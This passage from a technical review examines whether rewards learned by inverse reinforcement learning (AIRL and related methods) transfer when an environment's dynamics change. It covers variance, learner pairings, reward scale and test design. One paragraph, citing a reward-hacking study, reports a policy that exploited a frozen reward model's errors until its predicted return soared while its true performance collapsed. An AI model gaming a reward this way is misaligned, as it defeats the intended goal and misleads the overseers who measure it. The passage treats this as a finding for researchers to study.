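The delivery robot's reward failed because the dynamics changed, while the AIRL rewards in the maze were already failing before the change. We need a retraining score in the source environment to tell these two cases apart. Similar low scores in both environments don't show that a reward transfers, because a reward that already trains a poor policy in the source environment can't score much lower after the change.

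Many transfer studies report the sampler's score in the source environment and the new policy's score in the target, but not the score of a new policy trained from scratch in the source. The sampler's score can't replace that missing score, since the two moved in opposite directions in HalfCheetah. The sampler's score can also be misleadingly low. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, new agents trained on one frozen reward reached their destinations in 59.2% of episodes, against 4.2% for the policy that had trained alongside that reward.

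The HalfCheetah result also weakens the case for selecting rewards by the sampler's score, which Gleave and colleagues probably did with their AIRL runs. It doesn't prove that this selection is harmful, because McKinney and colleagues compared budgets rather than individual runs.

A low retraining score in the source environment can still result from poor policy learning rather than a bad reward, as Wulfe and colleagues point out. The two-room test avoids this problem by calculating the policy exactly, but that is possible only in small environments.

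### Variation between rewards and between policies

Chance affects both the learned reward and each policy trained on it, and a simple model separates the two effects. Write the score of policy j trained on reward i as

score = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ,

where μ is the method's long-run average, aᵢ is the luck of reward i and bᵢⱼ is the luck of that training run. Let aᵢ have standard deviation σ_r and bᵢⱼ have standard deviation σ_p, all independent. An experiment with R learned rewards and P policies per reward averages R values of a and RP values of b, so the variance of its average score is

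Var = σ_r²/R + σ_p²/(RP).

Training more policies per reward shrinks only the second term. The next table uses invented values of 40 points for σ_r and 20 points for σ_p.

| Rewards (R) | Policies per reward (P) | Total policies | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1,600 + 8 | 40.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 320 + 80 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 160 + 8 | 13.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 32 + 8 | 6.3 |

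Five policies trained on five different rewards give a better estimate of the method's average than 50 policies trained on one reward. The single-reward experiment also looks more precise than it is. Its 50 scores vary by only about 20 points, so the standard error calculated from them is 20/√50 = 2.8, a fourteenth of the correct value. If the method averages 200 but the one learned reward happens to be a lucky one whose policies average 240, the experimenter will report a 95% interval of roughly 234 to 246, which excludes the method's true average. The interval is still correct for that reward, so it is enough for someone who plans to use that particular reward.

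Gleave and colleagues trained all nine maze policies on one selected reward, which corresponds to R = 1. Metz and colleagues used five feedback datasets with five seeds, which captures both kinds of variation but can't separate them.

The HalfCheetah design trains five policies on each of ten rewards, so σ_p and σ_r can be estimated separately. The spread among policies trained on the same reward estimates σ_p. The variance of the ten reward averages estimates σ_r² + σ_p²/P, and subtracting σ_p²/P gives an estimate of σ_r². McKinney and colleagues give 90% confidence bands for their curves but do not say how they grouped the runs. With the invented values above, treating all 50 runs as independent would give a standard error of about 6 instead of 13. Averaging the five scores for each reward and calculating the interval from the ten averages would avoid this error.

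How many policies to train per reward depends on the costs. If learning a reward costs c_r and training a policy on it costs c_p, the variance for a given total cost is smallest when

P = (σ_p/σ_r) × √(c_r/c_p).

If learning the reward takes eight times as long as training a policy, the invented values give P = 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4, so it would be best to train one or two policies per reward and spend the rest of the computing time on more rewards. At least two policies per reward are needed to tell the two kinds of variation apart.

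In the two-room test σ_p is essentially zero, because each frozen reward has exactly one ideal policy of the kind that McKinney and colleagues calculated. The difference between the good results and the near-zero ones therefore came from the learned rewards. An average over those 20 seeds would have hidden that many of the rewards were useless. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a similar case where a policy continued to train on a frozen reward model. In one seed, the policy exploited the model's errors until its predicted return was far above anything achievable and its true performance collapsed, but the average over all seeds barely changed.

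## PPO paired with SAC: how the learning algorithm and reward scale alter the result

The ant experiments differ as much in their learning algorithms as in their rewards. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the algorithm is the main reason other groups got poor transfer from AIRL. They recommend PPO for learning the reward in the source environment and SAC for training the new policy in the target.

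PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an *on-policy* learner. It collects experience with the current policy, updates the policy, and then discards that experience. SAC is *off-policy*. It also learns from experience that earlier policies collected, which it keeps in a buffer and reuses many times, so it usually needs far fewer environment steps than PPO.

### Five transfers, four pairings of learners

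Zhang and colleagues used five pairs of environments. Two of them, the moved wall and the disabled legs, come from the 2017 experiments.

| Source | Target |
|---|---|
| maze with one wall | the same maze with the wall on the other side |
| maze with one wall | "Multi" maze, with one barrier more than "Double" |
| "Double" maze, more intricate than the first | "Multi" maze |
| healthy ant | ant with two disabled legs |
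| healthy ant | ant with legs twice as long |

For each pair, Zhang and colleagues learned the reward with PPO or SAC inside AIRL, then trained the new policy with PPO or SAC. They compared these four combinations with another off-policy IRL method (OPIRL), a copied policy, a random policy, and SAC trained on the true reward. Each result covers five seeds. They plot the scores as curves without giving numbers, so the next table can only summarise their descriptions.

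| Reward learned with | New policy trained with | Moved wall | Other four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | SAC | close to SAC on the true reward | close to SAC on the true reward |
| PPO | PPO | better than all but PPO with SAC | clearly worse than PPO with SAC |
| SAC | SAC | poor | poor |
| SAC | PPO | poor | poor |

Varying the two stages separately helps locate the problem. The rewards learned with SAC failed with both learners, while those learned with PPO worked with at least one. This suggests that the problem arises in the source stage.

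The top row also measures the transfer gap fairly, since SAC was trained on both the learned and the true reward. A gap near zero on the disabled ant would be a much better result than that of Fu and colleagues, who reached 41% of the true-reward score. Zhang and colleagues did not train PPO on the true reward, so the gap can't be measured for retraining with PPO. Its weaker scores in the harder mazes may only mean that PPO performs poorly there with any reward.

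The five pairs are not independent tests, because they involve only three source environments and one lucky reward could improve the results of two pairs. It is also unclear whether each of the five seeds had its own learned reward. But the combination of PPO and SAC still worked when Zhang and colleagues cut the expert data from a million steps to ten thousand.

A more serious problem is that the two learners had different amounts of training. According to *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier account of the experiment, the SAC version trained in the source environment for 1.5 million steps in the mazes and 3 million on the ant, while the PPO version trained for 5 million and 10 million. This was sensible, since PPO needs longer to imitate the expert. But the rewards then differ in both the learner and the length of training, and McKinney and colleagues found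 in HalfCheetah that the length of training alone can determine whether a reward works. Saving both rewards at several points and retraining from each would separate the two effects.

The SAC results also lack a test of retraining in the source environment, so the learned rewards may have been useless even before the environment changed. Using PPO doesn't guarantee success either. In the 2020 maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, an agent retrained with PPO on an AIRL reward failed in both mazes.

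### What Arnob found with SAC in both environments

Arnob used SAC with ten seeds in both environments. The runs succeeded in the moved-wall maze but failed on the disabled ant. So a reward learned with SAC can sometimes transfer, at least in the maze, although Zhang and colleagues report poor results there for the same pairing.

The robots were probably the same, since SAC trained on the true reward averaged 2,430 on Arnob's healthy ant and the demonstrations in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* average 2,519. But Arnob kept the old policy and also used a different reward.

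AIRL normally trains the policy on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s). Arnob compared four versions on the healthy ant, with and without the log π term and with either a state-only or a state-action reward. The state-only reward g, with no log π term and no shaping, did best by far. The comparison used a single seed because the difference looked too large to need more.

The starting position also mattered. To make the old policy explore more, Arnob let an expert act for up to 100 steps before the learning agent took over. This improved the maze scores and reduced the variation between runs. Expert help in the target environment makes this a much weaker test of transfer, but the improvement suggests that some of the bad runs came from poor exploration rather than a bad reward.

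### Two ways that SAC could spoil the reward

The log π term is one possible cause. The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, so AIRL's usual reward already contains a bonus for randomness, and SAC adds another.

The delivery robot's demonstrator goes left nine times in ten. With the correct f, a policy trained on f − log π learns to do the same. If SAC adds a second entropy bonus with weight 1, the odds of going left fall from 9 to √9 = 3, and the policy goes left only 75% of the time. With a weight of 0.2, it goes left 86% of the time. Because the policy can never match the demonstrator, its training against the discriminator never settles.

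Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varying over 50 design choices. They found that including the log π term in the discriminator significantly lowered performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. However, they measured imitation, not transfer, and they point out that AIRL's designers introduced the term for a different purpose. The term's poor performance with SAC also can't be the full explanation, because in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* the SAC version of AIRL imitated the expert better than the PPO version did in the same number of steps.

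The other possible cause is the buffer. AIRL's formula for D uses the current policy's π(a|s), which is correct if the discriminator compares the expert with the current policy. Arnob's discriminator instead compares the expert with the buffer, which holds behaviour from many old policies. Suppose the robot's current policy turns left nine times in ten, as the expert does, but only seven in ten of the turns in the buffer are to the left. The optimal discriminator then has exp f = π × (expert frequency / buffer frequency), which is 0.9 × 0.9/0.7 = 1.16 for left and 0.1 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.033 for right. The difference between the two values of f is 3.5, when it should be 2.2.

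This error might explain how a good policy can accompany a bad reward, since the exaggerated preference is still in the right direction in the source environment. We don't yet know how much harm the error does in practice. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) also trained the discriminator on data from older policies, which produced its largest improvement in a simple game of catching blocks. It used PPO and a limited number of recent batches, so the mismatch was probably smaller.

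Both suspicions are easy to test. One could remove the log π term, or store the probability each old policy gave to its chosen action and use that in D, then check whether SAC's rewards improve.

### The variance argument

Zhang and colleagues have a different explanation. In many off-policy methods, the learner weights each stored action by the ratio

ρ = π(a|s) / π_b(a|s),

where π_b is the policy that collected the data. This corrects for actions that the old policy took more or less often than the current one would. The ratio averages 1, and its variance is E[ρ²] − 1. If the robot's old policy chose each door half the time and the current one goes left nine times in ten, ρ is 1.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and the variance is 0.64. On-policy data always has a ratio of 1 and no variance.

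Zhang and colleagues multiply the update of the learner's value estimates by ρ and show that this adds noise. They argue that the noise interferes with AIRL's delicate recovery of the reward, so the source stage needs an on-policy learner. The reward is fixed in the target environment, and SAC's efficiency is useful there.

But SAC's standard update does not contain this ratio, and neither does the update that Arnob writes out. SAC takes a stored state, action and next state, which remain valid whichever policy chose the action, and draws the following action from the current policy. PPO does use a ratio, because it makes several passes over each batch of data while the policy changes, but it limits how much a large ratio can matter. Noise of this kind should also have harmed SAC's imitation, which was better than PPO's.

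The earlier account, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attributes AIRL's failure to SAC's randomness bonus instead. It derives an extra term in the recovered reward, γα times the expected value of log π*(a'|s'), where α is the weight of the bonus and π* is the policy with the highest ordinary return. Since π* depends on the dynamics, the recovered reward would too. But if each state has one best action, π* takes it with probability 1, and log 1 = 0, so the term disappears. AIRL's own theory also assumes an expert with a randomness bonus, so the bonus alone is unlikely to cause the failure.

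### A rank condition that does not identify the reward

Zhang and colleagues examine the learning algorithm because they believe they have ruled out AIRL itself as the problem. They offer a proof that AIRL's rewards are disentangled under a condition that almost any large environment satisfies. If the proof fails, the environment could again be the problem.

The proof starts from the equation that Fu and colleagues used for their Theorem 5.1. With b(s) for the error in the state-only learned reward and f for the potential (not AIRL's f), it is

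b(s) = γ Σ p(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s)

for every state s and every action a. Zhang and colleagues average this over the actions of the optimal policy, which gives (γP − I)f = b, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy and I is the identity matrix. They claim that if γP − I has rank |S| − 1, one less than the number of states, f must be constant. The error b would then be constant too, which they treat as harmless.

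For any γ below 1, however, the matrix has full rank. If it didn't, some non-zero list of numbers x would satisfy γPx = x. Each entry of Px is an average of the entries of x, so every entry of γPx is smaller in absolute value than the largest entry of x. No such x exists, so the stated condition never holds. Full rank also means that every possible error b has a matching f, so the averaged equation doesn't rule out any error.

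Zhang and colleagues deal with this by letting γ approach 1, where P − I can have rank |S| − 1. But that rank only guarantees that any two solutions f for the same b differ by a constant. They conclude that f itself is constant by setting b to zero, which assumes the result.

Averaging over actions removes the information about how their effects differ. Imagine two rooms, A and B, each with two doors that lead to A or B with equal probability. P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires, but the choice of door makes no difference. A learned reward that is 1 too high in A and 1 too low in B therefore fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the doors are then changed so that one always leads to A, a new policy may choose that door only because of the error in the learned reward. The single-action counterexample to decomposability satisfies the rank condition for the same reason.

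What identifies the reward is the comparison between actions. Subtracting the equation for action a₂ from the one for a₁ removes b:

Σ [p(s'|s,a₁) − p(s'|s,a₂)] f(s') = 0.

If only a constant f satisfies all of these equations, the reward is correct up to a constant. The delivery robot would meet this test if it could also wait in the hall, because going left, going right and waiting would make f equal in all three rooms. But the robot can never leave the dock or the cupboard, so two rows of P − I are all zeros and the rank is 1 instead of 2. The rank condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as both.

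They also argue that the condition holds robustly in large environments. Since P is unknown in practice, they draw it at random from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible list of next-state probabilities equally likely. They then examine the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks different patterns. They prove that one singular value is exactly 0 and that the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. If any of the others were near 0, the rank condition would only just hold. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match the proof.

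In the mathematical model, every state can lead to every other in a single step, whereas a point mass in a maze can only move to nearby positions. For a ring of 900 cells where each step goes one cell clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is 0.00002. Zhang and colleagues set some transition probabilities to zero to represent barriers, and the singular values move away from 1 as the barriers get wider. In a physical environment, nearly all the transition probabilities would be zero.

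These points don't count against the experiment. PPO followed by SAC did well in all five transfers, which is useful to know whatever the cause. But the proof gives no reason to expect the same result in other environments.

### Which reward did the new policy receive?

Fu and colleagues froze only g. The procedure Zhang and colleagues describe instead transfers log D − log(1 − D), which includes the shaping term and −log π(a|s). They don't specify whether π during retraining is the old policy or the new one.

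The −log π term is only an extra bonus for randomness if π is the new policy, but it rewards whatever the old policy avoided if π is the old one. In the second case, for the robot that turns left nine times in ten, f equals log π for both doors in the original building, so the reward is 0 for either door and a new policy learns nothing. After the rooms are swapped, the reward is −2.2 for left and +2.2 for right, twice the correct difference. Such a reward would fail retraining in the source environment but easily pass the transfer test, because the swap reverses which door is right. The moved wall also makes the old route wrong, so the possibility that π is the old policy needs to be ruled out, and the released code may settle it.

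### Why the size of the reward matters

Rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged but alters what SAC learns, as the earlier example of two actions that differ in value by 1 showed. SAC's ideal policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/α),

where Q is the value of an action, including later bonuses, the sum is over the available actions, and α is the weight of the bonus, also called the temperature. With the same two actions and α at 1, the effect builds up over a series of decisions:

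| Reward multiplied by | Probability of the better action | Probability of ten better actions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

For an agent that must get ten decisions right to reach its goal, the same reward is useless at one scale and almost perfect at another. Only the ratio of the reward to SAC's temperature, α, matters, so a paper needs to report both. When Ni and colleagues set α to 1 for AIRL and 0.2 for f-IRL, the effect was the same as making f-IRL's reward five times larger.

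Inverse reinforcement learning makes this worse because it infers the reward's scale from how consistent the demonstrator is. A demonstrator who chooses the left door nine times in ten implies a difference in value of log 9 = 2.2 between the two doors. One who chooses it 999 times in a thousand implies 6.9, even if both demonstrators want the same thing. The experimenter chose the true reward's scale for other reasons. Training SAC on the learned and true rewards with the same α therefore has the effect of using different amounts of randomness in the two runs, so the comparison isn't controlled.

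One remedy is to let SAC adjust α during training to keep the policy's randomness at a chosen level. Ideally, this cancels the effect of reward scale, because a reward ten times larger leads to an α ten times larger. Arnob tried both a fixed and an adjustable α on the true reward. A fixed α of 0.2 worked best for the healthy ant and an adjustable α worked best for the disabled ant, so the best setting in the source environment was not the best in the target.

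PPO without a randomness bonus has no built-in trade-off between reward and randomness. Its usual implementations also standardise the estimated advantage of each action within a batch, which removes most of the effect of reward scale on the policy. Scale can still affect how fast PPO learns, because the network that predicts returns has to fit larger or smaller numbers.

### When adding a constant changes the goal

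Under AIRL's theorem, the learned reward is the true reward plus an unknown constant. If all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. If an episode can end early, for instance when a robot falls over, longer episodes include the constant more times.

Suppose an agent gets 10 for reaching a goal 15 steps away, and the episode ends there. It can also wander until a time limit of 100 steps, or step off a ledge straight away. Ignoring discounting, the returns are:

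| Plan | True reward | With +1 per step | With −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | **10** | 25 | −5 |
| Wander until time runs out | 0 | **100** | −100 |
| Step off the ledge | 0 | 1 | **−1** |

The best plan in each column is in bold. With +1 per step, that plan is to wander until time runs out, and with −1 per step, it is to end the episode as fast as possible.

Potential shaping leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T) in the return of a run that ends in state s_T after T steps. If the episode can end in different states, the potential has to be 0 in all of them, or the shaping rewards some endings more than others.

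Rewards from a discriminator often have a fixed sign. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive and so favours long episodes, while the alternative, log D, is always negative and favours short ones. AIRL's combination of the two can take either sign. Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, warn that an agent with an always-positive reward may circle its goal without reaching it. In their navigation tasks, which also gave a true reward for success, training with the uncorrected imitation reward usually failed.

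Orsini and colleagues measured how much this bias can inflate a method's results. In five of their ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better, because the episode ends when the robot falls or drops a pen. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks, apparently because it rewarded the agent for staying upright, not because it captured the expert's behaviour.

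The advantage disappeared when they added an *absorbing state*, an idea from Kostrikov and colleagues. When an episode ends, the agent is treated as entering an extra state and staying there forever, and the discriminator also learns a reward for that state. Arnob's version adds γ r(absorbing)/(1 − γ) to the final reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every state, including the absorbing one, then raises the total for every episode by the same amount, however early the episode ends.

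A transfer test has to freeze the absorbing state's reward and carry it over with the rest of the learned reward. An injured robot probably falls more often than a healthy one, so an error in the value of falling could matter much more after the injury.

### Normalising rewards and observations

Researchers normalise learned rewards in several ways:

| Source | Method |
|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, using the latest data that trained the discriminator |
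| Żołna and colleagues, some tasks | subtract −log 0.5 = 0.69, the reward when the discriminator is undecided |
| Żołna and colleagues, other tasks | subtract the average reward of each batch |

Tucker and colleagues normalise the reward because it keeps changing while the policy trains, which disrupts the policy's estimates of future reward. They justify this by saying that rescaling and shifting a reward don't change the optimal policy, but that is guaranteed only if episodes can't end early. Their comparisons vary the amount of data and the form of the input, so they don't show how much the normalisation helped.

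In a transfer test, the data used to compute the mean also matters. Suppose a skilled policy earns an average learned reward of 1 per step and a beginner earns 0.2. After subtracting the skilled policy's mean, the beginner averages −0.8 per step, and if falling ends the episode, falling immediately may be its best option. Subtracting a running mean of the beginner's own rewards avoids this, but the reward for the same movement then drops as the policy improves, so the reward is not really frozen.

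Input scaling needs the same attention. Orsini and colleagues tested *observation normalisation*, which rescales each input, such as a joint's speed, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They calculated the original mean and standard deviation from either the expert's data or the policy's own data during training. Normalisation often had a much larger effect than the reward's form or the learning algorithm. It could help or harm, and the better option depended on the environment.

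Their score was the true return averaged over training, for roughly the best of 13 randomly chosen configurations, so it measures how well people can tune an imitation method. It doesn't directly show what happens to a frozen reward. But recalculating the input normalization for a new body can change the reward function even when the network's weights stay fixed. If the source ant's speed averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the reward network receives +1 for a speed of 4. If the experimenter recalculates these figures for a crawling ant with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the network receives +1 for a speed of 1.

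Orsini and colleagues also found that AIRL's reward form did best with demonstrations from trained programs, while GAIL's −log(1 − D) did best with demonstrations from people. The study had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, but the maze and ant experiments all use demonstrations from trained programs.

More recent work contains some checks of this kind. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* varies three settings that control how far the reward moves in each update, and finds that they have little effect over a fairly wide range. This result is useful to someone who wants to run the method, but it doesn't show whether the finished reward works with another learner or at another scale.

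### What a paper needs to disclose

A transfer score is hard to interpret without the following details:

- The learner in each stage, its number of steps, and whether the new policy started from random values. Without these, nobody can tell the PPO and SAC result from an effect of training length.

- The exact function that the experimenters froze. For AIRL this could be g, f or log D − log(1 − D), and in the last case it matters which policy supplies π.

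- The mean and standard deviation of the learned and true rewards on the same data, together with the temperature and whether it was adjustable.

- Every normalisation of rewards and observations, the data behind it, and whether it stayed fixed during retraining.

- The rule for ending an episode, and the reward that the agent receives afterwards.

- The score of the same learner on the true reward, ideally at several scales for both rewards. If the learned reward fails at one scale and succeeds at another, the failure says more about the learner's settings than about the reward.

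## LunarLander and random mazes: how the changes in dynamics are chosen

Even if a paper reports all of these details, its transfer score still depends on which change in dynamics the experimenters picked. Fu and colleagues chose one new wall position and one injury by hand, so we don't know how typical either change is. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 use other methods to choose the change.

| Method | Environments | Changes in dynamics | Runs | Form of the results |
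|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIRO | LunarLander | wind, at one setting | not stated with the test | images of landings |
| MAVRL | LunarLander, gridworlds, a two-link pendulum | a range of strengths for each change | 10 | curves of normalised return |
| Active IRL | gridworld mazes, small random problems | large sets from a random generator | 20 | worst loss over a set |

### Wind and gravity in LunarLander

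LunarLander is a small simulation in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* tests its method, PIRO, by learning a reward in still air, adding random wind and obtaining a new policy from the learned reward. The evidence is a set of images. The lander succeeds in most cases in still air and generally does well in wind, with some failures.

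The section on this test gives no wind strength or success rate. It also doesn't compare the new policy with a copied policy or with training on the true reward, so the wind may have been too weak to lower the old policy's performance either. The same paper evaluates imitation far more thoroughly, on nine tasks, with up to twelve competing methods and five runs each.

PIRO's designers expect good transfer because the method learns a reward function directly, while some rivals learn only action values, which depend on the dynamics. But an explicit reward can also encode the dynamics if it takes the action as an input, as AIRL's did. PIRO can also learn state-only rewards, and in a seven-by-seven gridworld with unchanged dynamics, such a reward closely matched the true one. However, the paper doesn't specify which form of reward the wind test used.

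*MAVRL* describes a more informative test in the same simulation. Its method fits one reward to up to four kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and "stops", which are moments when a supervisor would halt the agent. A program supplied all the feedback, which for LunarLander consisted of 32 demonstrations and 256 items of each other kind. The experimenters then froze the reward and trained new policies while raising gravity from 10 to 12 and wind power from 0 to 25.

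Each curve starts with the unchanged environment, which provides the retraining test that the 2017 experiments lacked. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a near-optimal one 100, the new policies start here:

| Feedback behind the reward | Score before the change |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.5 |
| Ratings | 56.6 |
| Stops | 69.3 |
| All four kinds | 93.5 |
| Demonstrations | 115.7 |

As gravity and wind increased, the policy cloned from demonstrations got much worse. The reward learned from demonstrations and the reward learned from all four kinds of feedback combined held up best. These two also scored highest at the start, so their high scores in strong wind partly reflect that initial advantage. Separating the advantage from robustness to the new dynamics would require a comparison with a policy trained on the true reward at each wind strength. Gravity and wind also increase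 together, so the curves can't show which of them caused the decline.

The error bars show one standard error over ten runs. A 95% interval would be more than twice as wide, which matters where curves run close together. According to an appendix, the transfer tests use the reward models from the best of 125 to 200 tuning trials, scored by true return in the unchanged environment. The same tuning applied to every kind of feedback, so it doesn't obviously favour one of them. But someone without the true reward couldn't tune this way and might get lower scores.

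### Why a small change can pass a wrong reward

A learned reward can be badly wrong and still work after a small change in dynamics, so it is useful to test changes of different strengths. If the reward includes a shaping term from a potential Φ, computed under the old dynamics T, it is off by γ(E_T[Φ(s')] − E_T'[Φ(s')]) under the new dynamics T'. This error depends on how much T and T' differ.

The *total-variation distance* (TV) between two sets of next-state probabilities is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of the probability can change the average of Φ by at most 1% of the range of Φ, so

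error per step ≤ γ × TV(T,T') × range(Φ),

where TV(T,T') is the largest distance for any state and action. With γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 and a range of 10, the error is at most 0.09 per step. Over a whole run it adds up to at most 0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9. One action can look 0.9 too good and another 0.9 too bad, so the learned reward can reverse their order only if their true values differ by 1.8 or less. If the best action in every state leads by more than that, the frozen reward still has the correct optimal policy.

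The delivery robot shows how long such a reward can go undetected. Its frozen reward favours the left door wherever that door leads. Suppose the builder makes each door sometimes lead to the wrong room, instead of swapping the rooms.

| Chance of the wrong room | True return, left | True return, right | Transfer gap of the frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
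| 0.3 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Every row uses the same wrong reward. An experimenter who tried only the first four buildings would report perfect transfer. The bound guarantees the right choice only up to a chance of about 4.5%, because it allows for an error at every step, but the robot makes only one real decision.

Total-variation distance can't distinguish small changes in gravity from large ones in LunarLander. When the engines are off and there is no random wind, only one next state is possible, so even a tiny increase in gravity moves all the probability to a different state and makes the largest distance 1. It is more useful to measure how far the next state moves. If it moves by at most d, and Φ changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error per step is at most γLd. This is again small for a small change in dynamics,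 provided that Φ does not change sharply between nearby states.

Both bounds cover only errors from absorbed dynamics. A reward can have other faults, and a small change may never send the agent to the places where they matter. *MAVRL* probably contains an example. In a gridworld with a cliff, new policies trained on the reward learned from all four kinds of feedback scored 100.0 in the original environment. But the reward's average EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.481, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 after shaping is removed. Two rewards that different probably favor different actions in some situations, but a test would reveal this only if the change put the agent in one of those situations.

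### Changes that are too large to test anything

The gridworld experiments in *MAVRL* show why making the change as large as possible can also fail. The agent's chosen action failed with probability p, and the agent then took one of the other four actions at random. The experimenters raised p from 0 to 0.8.

At p = 0.8, the agent takes the intended action with probability 0.2 and each of the four others with probability 0.8/4 = 0.2. The agent therefore moves at random whatever its policy, and all methods score 0. A policy trained on the true reward would also score 0.

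The effect builds up gradually. Random failures of this kind are equivalent to replacing the chosen action with a uniformly random one in a share 1.25p of the steps. For given values of the next states, the difference between two actions therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1.25p:

| p | Probability of the intended action | Remaining difference between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 75% |
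| 0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0% |

So the curves for good and bad rewards have to meet at the right-hand edge, and a narrowing lead there is not evidence about the rewards. The middle of the range is the most informative, because slips there are common enough to make a route beside a cliff a bad idea, but the agent still has enough control to avoid that route. There, the reward learned from all four kinds of feedback together kept higher returns than the cloned policy and most rewards learned from a single kind.

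These gridworld rewards depend only on the state, so they can't encode where each action led. The test mainly checks whether the learned values for the cliffs, traps and goals are right. The LunarLander rewards also take the action as an input, which makes them more likely to encode the dynamics.

The cloned policy's performance is weak evidence of how demanding the slips were. Under the paper's usual budget, the program gives only one demonstration per gridworld. One demonstration provides no good information about cells off its path, and slips push the agent into those cells. The cloned policy could therefore fail even if the expert's full policy still worked.

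Strong wind could also make all rewards look equally bad in LunarLander, by preventing any policy from landing. Detecting this would require a run on the true reward at the same wind strength.

### Which dynamics reveal a reward

The same question arises when learning a reward: which environments would expose the difference between a right answer and a wrong one? The robot makes the calculation short. Let x be the reward for going left in the hall minus the reward for going right, and let y be the reward per step in the dock minus the reward per step in the cupboard. The true reward has x = 0 and y = 1. In the standard model of a demonstrator, the odds of going left reveal the difference in value between the two doors. In the original building,

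x + 9y = 9.

The true reward satisfies this equation, but so does the frozen reward, with x = 9 and y = 0. No number of demonstrations in this building can tell them apart. If the demonstrator also works in the building with the rooms swapped, the observer gets a second equation,

x − 9y = −9,

and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the general condition to Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022). Two experts with the same reward and different dynamics T₀ and T₁ determine a state-action reward up to a constant exactly when

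rank [E − γT₀, E − γT₁] = 2|S| − 1.

Each matrix has a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state, and E copies a state's potential to all of its actions. The columns of E − γT₀ span the shaping terms that can't be identified from behaviour under T₀. Each expert has |S| independent terms of this kind. Adding a constant to every reward is always among the terms they span, so the two experts' spans share at least one direction and the rank can't exceed 2|S| − 1. If the rank reaches that number, the two experts together determine the reward up to an additive constant.

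The robot's two buildings give a rank of 4, but the condition requires 5. They don't determine the hall's own reward. That reward matters only if the robot can stay in the hall, as when a door jams.

The condition assumes perfect knowledge of both experts' policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, a pair of environments can satisfy the condition and still be nearly useless. Suppose the second building is identical to the first, except that its doors lead to the wrong room 1% of the time. Its equation is x + 8.82y = 8.82, and the solution is still unique. But if the observer's first measurement is 8.82 instead of 9, an error of 2%, the solution becomes x = 8.82 and y = 0, which is almost exactly the frozen reward that fails after the swap. With the swapped building as the second source, the same error gives x = −0.09 and y = 0.99.

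Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a more extreme case. In a world with two states and two actions, the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In one environment the actions have no effect on the next state, and in the other they have an effect of size β. When β is tiny, both experts choose almost at random, so the negative of the true reward explains their behaviour almost as well as the true reward. The rank condition still holds, as it does for every β above 0. In a third environment, where the actions do matter, the policy for the negated reward loses about 4.81.

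They replace the yes-or-no condition with *principal angles*, which measure how far apart the two sets of undetectable shaping terms point. The smallest angle is always 0, because of the shared constant. The next one, θ₂, controls the result for two experts:

loss under any dynamics ≤ ε / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here ε is the largest amount by which either expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on the experts' randomness. When θ₂ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

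The experiment tested the prediction in a windy gridworld. Two experts faced equally strong winds from different directions, and the reward learned from them was then tested with wind from a third direction and in still air with the actions shuffled. Stronger winds made the experts' environments more different, and the learned rewards transferred better, as the theorem suggests. Each expert gave between a thousand and a million demonstrations.

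With a single expert, the guarantee covers only nearby dynamics. The relevant quantity is the largest principal angle, θ_max, and part of the bound grows with its squared sine. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

sin θ_max ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) × ‖T − T'‖,

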